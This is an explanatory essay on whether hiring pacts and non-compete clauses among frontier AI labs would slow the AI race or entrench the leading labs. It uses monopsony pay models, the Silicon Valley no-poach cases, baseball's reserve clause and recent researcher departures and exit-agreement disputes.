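# Hiring and mobility restraints among AI developers: would they slow the race or entrench the leading labs?

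## What a hiring restraint is, and why AI labs might want one

A hiring restraint is a limit on where people may work next, or on who may offer them a job. Employers in many industries use such limits to keep staff and protect trade secrets, and competition authorities pursue some of them as cartels. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, compete for an unusually small pool of researchers. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), and Meta has spent heavily to keep up with them. If these companies agreed not to hire from one another, or made it harder for researchers to leave, they might compete less intensely and take more care over safety. They might also shut out new rivals and free themselves from pressure by their own staff.

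### Joint restraints and exit restraints

A joint restraint is a limit that competing employers agree between themselves. An exit restraint binds the worker, whoever the next employer is.

Suppose Lab B wants to hire a researcher who works at Lab A. Under a no-cold-calling agreement, Lab B promises Lab A that its recruiters will not approach her, but she can still apply and Lab B can still hire her. Under a no-hire agreement, Lab B turns her away even if she applies. Lawyers call both of these no-poach agreements. Under a pay cap, Lab B may hire her, but the two labs have agreed on a maximum salary, so she gains little by moving. In each case the agreement is between the labs, and the researcher signs nothing and may never learn of it.

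The UK government's *Competing for talent* (2025), a guide for employers from the Competition and Markets Authority, covers formal contracts but also informal understandings, "gentleman's agreements" and one-sided promises, where Lab B agrees to leave Lab A's staff alone without getting the same promise in return. In its example of a pay cap, one member of an industry forum emails the others to ask whether their staff are also pressing for more money, and six companies end up limiting raises for certain roles to 2%. These agreements can also involve employers that sell different products, since a manufacturer and a software company that both want software engineers compete in the labour market.

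An exit restraint is a term in the researcher's own contract, usually a non-compete clause. *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), a British government paper, describes these clauses as restricting a person's ability to work for, or establish, a competing business after leaving a job. Under such a clause, the researcher at Lab A cannot join Lab B, or join or found a start-up in the same field, until a set time has passed.

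A no-poach agreement binds only the companies that made it, so an AI researcher can still work for any other company or start her own. A non-compete clause blocks those options too, but it expires, whereas a no-poach agreement lasts as long as the employers choose.

### Why a few researchers matter so much

A company with enough money can buy chips and build data centres, but experienced people are harder to hire. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a relatively small group of researchers and engineers who know how to train and improve frontier models. Their work affects how quickly a lab's models improve, whether its research turns into products, and whom it can recruit next, since good researchers want to work with other good researchers.

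These people know things that outsiders can't read anywhere, such as which mixture of training data worked, what to do when a large run becomes unstable, and which promising ideas failed at full scale. Labs have also become more careful about what they publish. Nolan notes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI to stop competitors from benefiting. But a rival that hires an embargoed paper's author gets the finding anyway, and probably also learns about the failed experiments behind it, which no paper would have reported. Trade secret law forbids her to take documents or code, but it cannot easily stop her from using what she remembers about what tends to work.

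Researchers also need good judgement. A full-scale training run ties up many chips for weeks or months, and even a rich lab can afford only a few such runs. Researchers therefore have to decide from small experiments what will work in a large one, and a bad guess wastes money and time.

Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Shibu, 2025). The Information estimated that 14 researchers Meta had just recruited would probably cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in bonuses, salaries and shares. Even if they cost close to a billion, that would be under 2% of one year's infrastructure spending, and the group would only have to make that hardware slightly more productive to cover its own cost. So a company can have good reason to make very high offers, and those offers can alarm the researchers'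 current employers.

### How much researchers move

In June 2025, OpenAI was the company losing researchers. Meta's latest model, Llama 4, had made little impression, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Within days Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI, according to reports that Axios (2025) collected. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

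On 30 June Zuckerberg sent a memo naming 11 research hires. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company. The memo left out three researchers who had quit OpenAI's Zurich office together, so OpenAI lost at least ten researchers to Meta.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Meta paid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of $100 million signing bonuses, but Shibu reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told his staff that Altman was being dishonest. The two had opposite reasons to distort the figure, so it is best treated as unsettled. Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted an offer from Meta. In July, however, Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had joined from OpenAI the month before, chief scientist of its new group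 (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). Meta evidently thought highly of him. It kept recruiting, and by December Chen was saying that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports and had $10 billion to spend on talent (Fortune, 2025).

A year later, DeepMind was the company losing people. Nolan's figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies in August 2026. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all direct rivals. If these four companies had made a no-hire agreement and kept to it, 60% of the leavers could not have made the moves they did.

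DeepMind was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, but far more slowly than before. It hired about two people in these roles for each one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The ratios for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. The periods differ, and Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives and may miss people with no public profile, so small gaps between companies mean little, but the gap between Anthropic and the others is large. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports an earlier count by the investment firm SignalFire that fits this pattern. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

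Departures tend to come in clusters. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini models, went to OpenAI within a day of Jumper's move. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to start a company, Discovery Loop. A no-poach agreement between the big labs might have stopped Jumper and Shazeer, but it would not have stopped Dean, because none of those labs was hiring him.

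A firm can restrain its own staff without an agreement with other firms. DeepMind's contracts in Britain keep some researchers from joining a rival for six months, or a year for some senior ones, while paying them full salary, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google says the clauses are standard in the market and that it uses them selectively. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), British law allows such clauses where they are reasonable but California does not enforce them, so some of the British staff have thought about moving there.

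### What the labs would gain, and whether they have a pact

The most obvious motive for a joint restraint is to save money. OpenAI began to revise its pay after Meta's raid, and it had already made counteroffers to researchers whom Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, was trying to recruit. Nolan's 2025 article, drawing on Reuters, reported that some of these included bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more. Labs that agreed not to recruit from each other could avoid much of this spending.

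Employers usually give a more respectable reason, which is that a company will not pay to train people if a competitor can then hire them away. Economists call this problem investment hold-up. *Antitrust in Labour Markets* (Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz, 2024), written by three European Commission officials, sets out the argument. It has some force in AI, where a lab pays for the failed runs from which its researchers learn. In general, though, the officials consider the net benefits of no-poach agreements uncertain and think that employers can usually get the same protection by less restrictive means.

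A third possible motive is safety. A lab's leaders may sincerely believe that rivals are forcing them to hurry, and that everyone could slow down if labs competed less for staff. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this motive from the first, because both lead to the same agreement. That is a reason to judge a pact by its likely effects and give little weight to the signatories' stated motives.

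A hiring restraint would benefit some labs more than others. DeepMind, which has been losing people to the other three, would have the most to protect. Anthropic would give up its best source of experienced staff.

No hiring pact among frontier labs is publicly known as of early December 2026. The cooperation that OpenAI disclosed in September concerns safety and the pace of development (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). The consumer lawsuit that followed alleges that labs agreed to slow AI down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

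A lack of public reports would prove little by itself, because no-poach agreements are typically secret, as Aresu and colleagues point out. Several Silicon Valley companies kept theirs from 2005 to 2009 without telling their engineers. The record of who hired whom is better evidence, since companies keeping a general no-hire agreement would not be taking senior scientists from each other month after month. A narrower agreement, such as a quiet understanding between two labs not to cold-call each other's staff, could exist alongside all that movement, but there is no public sign of one.

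### The dispute in premises

A pact is therefore a hypothetical, and people who care about AI risk could reasonably come down on either side of it. The case for restraint runs like this:

1. A pact reduces the number of strong labs. Companies that have fallen behind can no longer hire their way back to the frontier, and new ones cannot find experienced people.
2. Fewer strong labs race less. Each feels less pressure to cut safety work in order to be first.
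3. When labs race less, the risk falls that one of them builds or releases a system that does enormous harm.

The case against starts from the researchers:

1. A pact gives employers power over researchers, who lose their best alternative to staying put. Their pay suffers, and so does their ability to object to what the lab is doing.
2. It blocks new labs, which depend on people who learned the work at established ones.
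3. Labs that fear neither new competitors nor the loss of their own staff answer to no one, and a lab that answers to no one may take risks that everybody else would refuse.

The first premise of the case for restraint and the second premise of the case against are nearly the same factual claim, that a pact would keep the field small. The two sides disagree about whether a small field is good. If the claim were false, the case for restraint would fail, because the rest of the argument depends on it. The case against would be weaker, since labs would still face outside competitors, but the harm to researchers would remain.

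The claim also depends heavily on the kind of restraint. Meta, for example, tried to return to the frontier in 2025 by spending on new hires, and Zuckerberg's memo set a timeline of about a year for the new group to get there. A no-poach agreement would have stopped Meta only if Meta had signed it, and a company that is behind has the least reason to sign. The agreement also wouldn't cover founders such as Dean's group. To keep the field small, the leading labs would probably have to add exit restraints to any no-poach agreement, but exit restraints are void in California, where many of their researchers work.

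Both arguments may be sound. Three or four protected labs might race less than ten exposed ones and still be accountable to nobody. The choice would then depend on which danger is greater, and on whether governments or anyone else could discipline the labs as competitors and departing staff had before.

The analysis below assumes that the labs would keep a pact once they had made it, which is optimistic. A lab that wins most of the contests for staff would be tempted to cheat, and Anthropic has lately been winning nearly all of them. But cheating would be hard to hide, because when a well-known researcher changes employer, the press usually reports it within days.

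## How a hiring pact gives employers power over pay

A researcher's pay depends largely on what other employers would pay her. If her lab pays her far less than she adds to its revenue, a rival can offer more and still profit from hiring her. A pact that stops rivals from hiring her therefore lets her lab pay less. Economists have a formula for this effect, and they have estimated what such pacts cost workers in computing and professional baseball, two industries that depend on unusual talent.

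### The formula

In a perfectly competitive labour market, a lab that cut pay by 1% would lose all its researchers. In practice most would stay, because they like the work, don't want to move, or haven't heard of a better job. An employer in this position has monopsony power, which means it can pay people less than they contribute because they have few alternatives.

Economists measure an employer's power over pay by ε, the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for a firm when its pay changes by 1%. When ε is low, few people leave after a pay cut, so the employer has more power. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a review of the research, gives the example of a firm with an ε of 2, which would lose 20% of its workforce if it cut wages by 10%.

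The formula for pay follows from the cost of one more hire. Suppose a lab employs L researchers and pays each of them w. To attract one more, it has to raise its pay slightly, and everyone who already works there gets the same raise. Adding one person to a staff of L is an increase of 1/L, which takes a raise of w/(εL) each. Across L people, those raises cost w/ε. The new hire therefore costs w + w/ε, and the lab keeps hiring until this equals v, the amount that one more researcher adds to revenue:

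w × (1 + 1/ε) = v, so w = v × ε / (1 + ε)

Suppose each researcher at a lab adds $5 million a year. If ε is 4, the lab pays each of them $4 million, because hiring more people at higher pay would lose money. If it has 100 researchers and wants four more, it must raise everyone's pay by 1%, to $4.04 million. The four new researchers cost about $16.2 million and the raises for the other 100 cost $4 million, so each new hire costs just over $5 million, slightly more than she would add.

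If ε is only 2, the lab pays about $3.3 million. The markdown, the gap between what a worker adds and what she is paid, grows from a fifth of her contribution to a third. A pact that lowered ε from 4 to 2 would cut each researcher's pay by about $670,000 a year, or one-sixth.

Caldwell and her co-authors collected 73 studies that estimate ε. Most estimates lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. The studies cover work as different as hospital nursing and small online tasks, so the median is a poor guide to any particular lab. But it suggests that most employers have considerable power over pay even without a pact.

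### Why a pact lowers ε

A researcher at Lab A who is unhappy with her pay might leave for Lab B, Lab C, a start-up or a university, or she might stop working. How strongly she responds to Lab A's pay is roughly the sum of her readiness to take each of these options. If Labs A, B and C agree not to hire from one another, Labs B and C drop out of that sum. A no-cold-calling agreement has a similar but weaker effect, because it makes her less likely to learn that Lab B wants her. Caldwell and colleagues likewise describe restrictions on mobility as narrowing the set of jobs that workers consider.

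One model in their review suggests how large the effect could be. It sets a firm's ε equal to the whole market's responsiveness divided by the firm's market share. Suppose that four equal labs are the only employers of frontier researchers, and that a 1% pay cut by all of them together would drive 1% of researchers out of the field. Each lab then has an ε of 4 and pays $4 million to a researcher who adds $5 million. If the four acted as a single employer, ε would be 1 and they would pay $2.5 million. Economists have criticised this model. Few pacts would be so complete, so $2.5 million is close to the worst that researchers could expect under these assumptions.

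### What eight Silicon Valley companies agreed

From at least 2005 until 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar were parties to secret agreements, each between two companies. The table is based on the US Department of Justice's announcements of its three cases: *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* (2010), *Justice Department Requires Lucasfilm to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* (2010) and *Justice Department Requires eBay to End Anticompetitive "No Poach" Hiring Agreements* (2014).

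| Companies | In force by | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | 2005 | No cold calls; each told the other when it made an offer to the other's employee, and did not go above its first offer |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | No cold calls |
| Apple and Google | 2006 | No cold calls |
| eBay and Intuit | 2006 | No recruiting from each other; eBay also turned away Intuit staff who applied |
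| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google did not cold-call Intuit's staff |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | No cold calls |

The agreements were simple to run. Recruiters worked from lists with names such as "Do Not Call", and senior executives dealt with breaches themselves. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, emailed his counterpart at Google, Eric Schmidt, to say that he would be "very pleased" if Google's recruiting department stopped doing this. Schmidt apologised and promised that Google would dismiss the recruiter "within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley face. *Policy Brief: Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) reproduces the exchange.

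Some of the executives were frank about their reasons. Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, testified that recruiting by other firms "messes up the pay structure". Lucasfilm's founder, George Lucas, said his company could not enter a bidding war because "we don't have the margins for that sort of thing". Both statements appear in Judge Lucy Koh's 2014 *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements* (US District Court for the Northern District of California).

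Catmull's remark helps explain how a ban on phone calls could affect the pay of people whom nobody would have called. The companies set salaries by formal scales and tried to keep pay fair between colleagues. If Pixar gave one animator a large raise to stop her from leaving, others at her level would expect one too. When Koh (2015) approved the final settlement in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, she accepted expert evidence that such systems of "internal equity" made the companies' salary structures move together. The formula describes this situation, in which the cost of a new hire includes raises for existing staff.

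A whistleblower alerted the Justice Department, which began to investigate in early 2009. The press reported the investigation that June, and the companies gave up the agreements by about the end of the year. In September 2010 the department sued six of them and settled the same day. The settlement, a five-year court decree, barred them from any agreement that would stop someone from competing for employees. Lucasfilm accepted similar terms in December 2010. eBay fought its case and settled in 2014.

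The decrees did not compensate the employees, who brought a class action in 2011 against all the companies except eBay. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. In April 2014 the other four agreed to pay $324.5 million, but Koh rejected the deal. The first three companies had accounted for only 5% of the affected workers' wages, so at the same rate the other four would owe at least $380 million, and the employees' case had become much stronger since then. Koh approved a settlement of $415 million in September 2015, which gave the 64,466 class members about $5,770 each. Together the settlements came to about 14% of the roughly $3 billion that the employees' expert estimated they had lost.

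### How much pay fell

Some economists doubted that the agreements had much effect. The Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech* argued that the effect was probably small because employees could still apply for jobs at the other companies. However, Intuit's employees could not do this at eBay. *The Silicon Valley wage suppression conspiracy*, a 2014 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that pay in the industry was high and rising, and that most cartels of this kind collapse when one or two members break ranks.

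Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, tested whether the agreements had lowered pay. He applied a method called difference-in-differences to salaries that workers had reported to the website Glassdoor. If, for example, engineers at Google earned 5% less than engineers with the same job title at Microsoft while the agreements were in force, and the same as them afterwards, the estimated effect would be the change in the gap, five percentage points. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the companies and of anything that moved pay at all of them equally, such as a recession. The Justice Department forced the companies to end the agreements, so they did not choose the timing to suit their own pay plans.

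Using this method, Gibson estimated that the agreements lowered salaries by 5.6% on average. The 2021 version of his study put the figure at 4.8%, according to *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022), a summary by IZA, the research institute that issued that version. The version later published in *The Economic Journal* also gives 5.6%. The salary gap between the colluding companies and the others began to close after 2009 and was gone by 2012. The formula gives a 5.6% cut when ε falls from 4 to about 3.1, so the agreements could have had this effect without changing workers' choices very much.

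The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* converts the estimate into a loss of about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. On those figures, the companies that settled paid back about 14 cents for each dollar their staff lost to the agreements, so they probably saved far more than they paid, even after being caught.

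Stock bonuses fell much more than salaries. The 2021 estimates range from about 40% in Gibson's own policy brief to 48% in IZA's summary. Job ratings on Glassdoor, on a scale of one to five stars, were 0.2 stars lower for pay and benefits and 0.1 lower for career opportunities. Ratings of senior management hardly changed, which Gibson takes as a sign that most employees did not know about the agreements, even though they apparently noticed that they were underpaid.

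A few of the study's weaknesses matter for AI. Glassdoor's salary figures are fairly reliable, but its figures for other pay are not. In an early draft of *Employer market power in Silicon Valley*, Gibson (2019) compares them with what the employees in the class action had earned. In 2008, one software engineer at Intuit received a salary of $91,300, almost exactly the Glassdoor average for that job, and $83,877 in other pay, compared with a Glassdoor average of $9,021. The estimate for stock bonuses is therefore much less certain than the one for salaries.

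The data also begin only in 2007, when many of the agreements were already in force, so the study relies entirely on what happened when they ended. Something else may have raised pay at the colluding companies around that time. Google, for example, gave all its staff a raise of at least 10% at the start of 2011, when Facebook, which had no such agreement with Google, was hiring away its engineers, so Facebook's growth may explain some of the recovery. The comparison could also understate the harm, if Microsoft and Amazon were able to pay their own people less because eight other companies were bidding less.

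Gibson's conference slides on an early version of the study show how much the result depends on the sample. Technical staff lost about 3% of salary for each agreement their employer had made, and he found no clear effect on other employees. This pattern is consistent with the companies' competition for engineers. In a smaller sample of people who had posted their salaries to see other people's, the estimates were also negative but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The best available estimate is a loss of around 5%, but the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

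The agreements also lasted for years without any court to enforce them, contrary to what the argument on Marginal Revolution would imply. *Labor Market Collusion through Common Leadership* (Prager et al., 2023) offers an explanation. It examines alleged agreements among more than fifty technology companies and finds that pairs of firms were more likely to make one after they began to share executives or board members. Jobs ran both Apple and Pixar, and Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, sat on Apple's and advised Google. The heads of today's frontier labs are mostly open rivals, so a pact between them would need some other source of trust.

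### Baseball's reserve clause

American baseball clubs kept a much stricter pact for almost a century. In 1879 the National League's club owners secretly agreed that each club could reserve five players whom the others would not hire. They later extended the rule to whole teams and wrote it into players' contracts, where it became known as the reserve clause. When a contract ran out, the club could renew it for a year, and the clubs treated each renewed contract as renewable too. A player who disliked his salary could refuse to play or find other work, but no other major league club would take him.

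Baseball is useful for studying pay because each player's performance is recorded in detail. In *Pay and Performance in Major League Baseball* (1974), Gerald Scully used data from the 1968 and 1969 seasons to estimate how hitting and pitching affected the share of games a team won, and how winning affected its revenue. He combined the two estimates to calculate how much money a player of a given quality brought in. The average player received about 11% of that amount, or about 20% after Scully subtracted training and other expenses. Star players received about 15% after the same deductions. In the formula, pay at 20% of contribution corresponds to an ε of 0.25, far below almost any value found in an ordinary labour market.

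The pact broke down in 1975, when an arbitrator ruled that a club could renew a contract only once. Under a 1976 labour agreement, players with six years of service became free agents, who could sign with any club. The average salary rose from about $51,500 in 1976 to about $144,000 in 1980. Inflation accounts for less than half of that increase. Baseball's growing revenue explains some of the rest, but free agency gave clubs a stronger new reason to pay more than any other change in those years.

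The owners later tried to bring the old system back informally. For three off-seasons, beginning in 1985, they largely stopped bidding for one another's free agents. The average salary, which had risen every year since free agency began, stayed at about $412,000 from 1986 to 1987. Arbitrators found that the owners had colluded, and in 1990 the owners agreed to pay the players $280 million. During the collusion, players had agents who negotiated their contracts one by one, as top AI researchers may do, but this did not protect them, because an agent has little to bargain with if no other club will make an offer.

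### Rottenberg's argument, and why labs are different

In *The Baseball Players' Labor Market* (1956), Simon Rottenberg argued that the reserve clause made little difference to where players ended up and mainly affected who got the money. He was responding to the owners, who publicly defended the clause by saying that without it the richest clubs would hire all the best players.

Suppose a player would add $200,000 a year to the revenue of a club in a small city and $300,000 to that of a club in New York. If he is free to choose, New York can outbid the small club, and he moves there for a salary between the two figures. Under the reserve clause he belongs to the small club, but that club can sell his contract to New York. Any price between $200,000 and $300,000 makes both clubs better off, so he still moves to New York, but the small club collects the money instead of him.

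If this were true of AI labs, a hiring pact would be unfair to researchers but would not affect the race. The lab that could make the most of each researcher would still get her by paying another lab for her. The case for restraint assumes that a pact would stop lagging companies from getting the people they need, so it holds only if Rottenberg's argument fails.

There are good reasons to think it does fail. Rottenberg's clubs could sell a player's contract because it tied him to the buyer. A researcher in California can resign whenever she likes, so Lab B would be unwise to pay Lab A a large fee for someone who might leave the next month. An ordinary no-poach agreement also sets no price for releasing an employee. Apple did not sell Google the right to call its engineers, and when the two companies kept to their agreement, some engineers stayed in jobs where they were less useful than they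 might have been elsewhere.

Labs could agree on release fees for researchers, much as football clubs do for players. Something similar already happens in a reverse acqui-hire, in which a large firm hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company. Some of the money then goes to the start-up and its investors. But even if frontier labs had such a system among themselves, Lab A might refuse to release a researcher to Lab B. Unlike a baseball player, who takes little but his skill to a new club, she would also take what she knows about Lab A's methods and failed experiments. Lab A would want to be paid for the damage this could do, and that price might exceed her value to Lab B.

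So a pact among labs would probably keep researchers where they are, which Rottenberg thought baseball's reserve clause did not do to players. This supports one step in the case for restraint. It also makes the pact more wasteful than the reserve clause, because researchers would lose pay and some would do less valuable work.

### Would it work on frontier researchers?

Frontier AI, like baseball, has few employers and very specialised workers. A person who can keep an enormous training run stable is worth millions to a company that does such runs and much less to a bank or university. By Zeki Data's count, most of the people who left DeepMind went to one of three direct rivals, so a no-hire agreement among the four companies would remove the outside offers that matter most.

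A hiring pact would not remove every other bidder, and outsiders with enough money can keep pay up by themselves. OpenAI made its large counteroffers to keep researchers from Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that no pact among the big labs would have covered. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed in spring 2025 not to hire from one another, Meta's offers would have driven up pay within weeks despite the agreement, as Facebook's did at Google in 2010. A pact could hold down pay as much as baseball's reserve clause did only if nearly every rich bidder joined. The clause worked because a player had nowhere else to play major league baseball, whereas a famous AI researcher can find investors and start a lab.

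In Scully's figures, baseball's stars lost the largest share of what they were worth, because the reserve clause left them with no better outside option than other players had. A pact among AI labs might well do the reverse and hurt famous researchers less than the lesser-known majority. Jeff Dean could leave Google and start a company, but an engineer who excels at one part of the training process and is unknown to most investors would depend on the labs that had signed. She would probably lose a larger share of her pay than Dean would.

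The formula assumes that a lab pays everyone in a job the same, but frontier labs negotiate individually with their most valued researchers, so each one's pay depends more directly on her own best outside offer. Much of that pay also comes as shares, and labs can cut new share grants more easily than salaries. By Gibson's uncertain estimate, stock bonuses in Silicon Valley fell about eight times as far as salaries did. A 5% loss of salary could therefore go with a much larger loss of total pay. However, a pact does not take away shares that a researcher already owns, and if it raises the lab's profits, she gets a little of the lost pay back as a shareholder.

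A pact might not lower pay. In the model from Gibson's 2019 draft, an agreement among some of a market's employers can leave average pay unchanged, or raise it, if people are more productive after they move or can move easily. Both conditions are plausible in AI, where a researcher might get much more done with a better-equipped lab's chips. But the model covers only three firms, and the real agreements in Silicon Valley and baseball seem to have lowered pay.

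A pact like Silicon Valley's, which covered mainly cold calls and left out several large employers, would probably cost frontier researchers about 5% of their pay, as it did engineers there, and more in shares. If all the leading labs refused to hire from one another, a loss of a sixth of pay, as in the worked example, is a more reasonable guess, though nobody has measured ε for these researchers. The first premise of the case against restraint is therefore well supported on pay, although these researchers are among the best paid people in the world.

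Lower pay would do little to slow the race. In the standard model, an employer with monopsony power also hires fewer people, because each extra hire raises everyone's pay, and fewer researchers might mean slower progress. But someone who would have earned $4 million at a frontier lab will still take $3.3 million if her next best job pays a tenth of that. The savings wouldn't speed the labs up much either, since researchers' pay is small compared with the cost of infrastructure, and even a large pay cut would buy few additional chips.

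## What researchers lose besides money

Frontier labs negotiate with their most valued researchers one at a time, and the result depends on what each side could do if the talks failed. The researcher would fall back on her outside option, the best alternative she has. Economists often describe the outcome like this:

pay = outside option + s × (value to the lab − outside option)

The part in brackets is the surplus, the amount by which she is worth more at this lab than anywhere else, and s is the share of it that she gets. She won't accept less than her outside option, and the lab won't pay more than she is worth to it, so her pay falls between the two. If they split the surplus evenly, her pay is halfway between them.

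Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to her current lab, $8 million to a rival and $4 million to a start-up, and that each would pay her that much if it had to. With open hiring, her best outside offer is the rival's $8 million. If she and her lab evenly split the $2 million difference between that offer and her value to the lab, she earns $9 million. If a pact stops the rival from hiring her, her best outside offer is the start-up's $4 million. The difference grows to $6 million, and her pay falls to $7 million.

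The pact also makes leaving cost her more. With open hiring, she would give up $1 million a year by moving to the rival. Under the pact, she would give up $3 million by moving to the start-up, even though her current job pays less than before. Her departure would cost the lab more too, which gives it some reason to keep her content, but the lab can still make her job much worse before she would leave.

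### Projects, computing time and publication

Researchers care about what they work on, how much computing time they get and what they may publish. In the simplest version of the theory, a pact would not change any of these. If the freedom to publish is worth $1 million a year to a researcher and costs her lab $600,000, both gain when the lab grants it and pays her, say, $800,000 less, whether or not a rival is bidding for her. If it costs the lab $2 million, she would do better to take extra money instead. The offers she could get elsewhere affect only the total value of her pay and conditions.

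That result assumes that the lab keeps its promises. A contract can fix a salary, but it seldom fixes how many chips a team will have next year. If the lab breaks a promise, her main remedy is to leave. In the example, she would put up with a broken promise worth up to $1 million a year to her before moving to the rival, or up to $3 million under the pact. Many terms also apply to a whole lab. Managers considering a stricter publication rule will think about how many people it would drive out, and a pact reduces that number.

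OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of its computing power over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. He soon joined Anthropic to do similar work, which a no-hire agreement between the two companies would have prevented.

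OpenAI has since broken up other safety teams. In August 2026 it divided the work of its Preparedness team, which planned for catastrophic risks, among other groups. CTech reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research. He may be right, but people who joined because of such a team had no contractual guarantee that it would continue.

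Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years because he wanted to do "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". People close to him said the company's leaders had refused him more computing power and staff, according to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. At DeepMind, a former engineer told Nolan that people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind has reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, and 13 of the paper's 29 authors have left. Companies have to set priorities and don't owe any researcher unlimited chips, but if rivals can hire these people, a manager who refuses a request has to consider that another lab might grant it.

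On top of the six-month embargo, DeepMind researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published at all, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the 2017 work on which today's language models are built. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

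In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki Data counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, according to Nolan, and Zeki thinks the stricter rules may have contributed. Rivals were also offering more cash, and shares that might soon be worth far more, so nobody can say how much the rules mattered.

More publishing may not make AI safer. A paper about a better training method helps every competitor, so someone who wants the race to slow down might welcome an embargo on it. But the Financial Times also found that DeepMind had made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products, which outsiders need to judge whether those products are safe. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy work on advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because of growing limits on what he could publish, according to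 Fortune (2024).

### Freedom to speak after leaving

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke it. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this in a report quoted by Willison (2024), and she put the likely value of those shares at millions of dollars.

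In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents showing that he and other executives had signed off on such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, though his signature does not prove that he had read them closely. Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from existing clauses.

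OpenAI imposed these terms even though its rivals were free to hire its staff. Recruits could hardly compare exit terms that former employees were forbidden to mention. Once the terms were public, any candidate choosing between OpenAI and another lab could ask about them, which gave the company a reason to act fast, though public embarrassment alone might have been enough.

DeepMind is now in a similar dispute. Some of its London staff have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave, the Washington Post reported in November 2026. Google says it does not enforce this clause against former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Existing staff want the clause removed from their own contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers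 want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats a remark by one of them: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

### Do rich employees need protection?

A pay cut from $9 million to $7 million is no hardship, so researchers' comfort would be a weak argument against a pact. It is still unfair for companies to agree in secret to underpay people, and the money would go to shareholders with no better claim to it. But a government that wanted to correct unfair pay would have many cases more urgent than this one.

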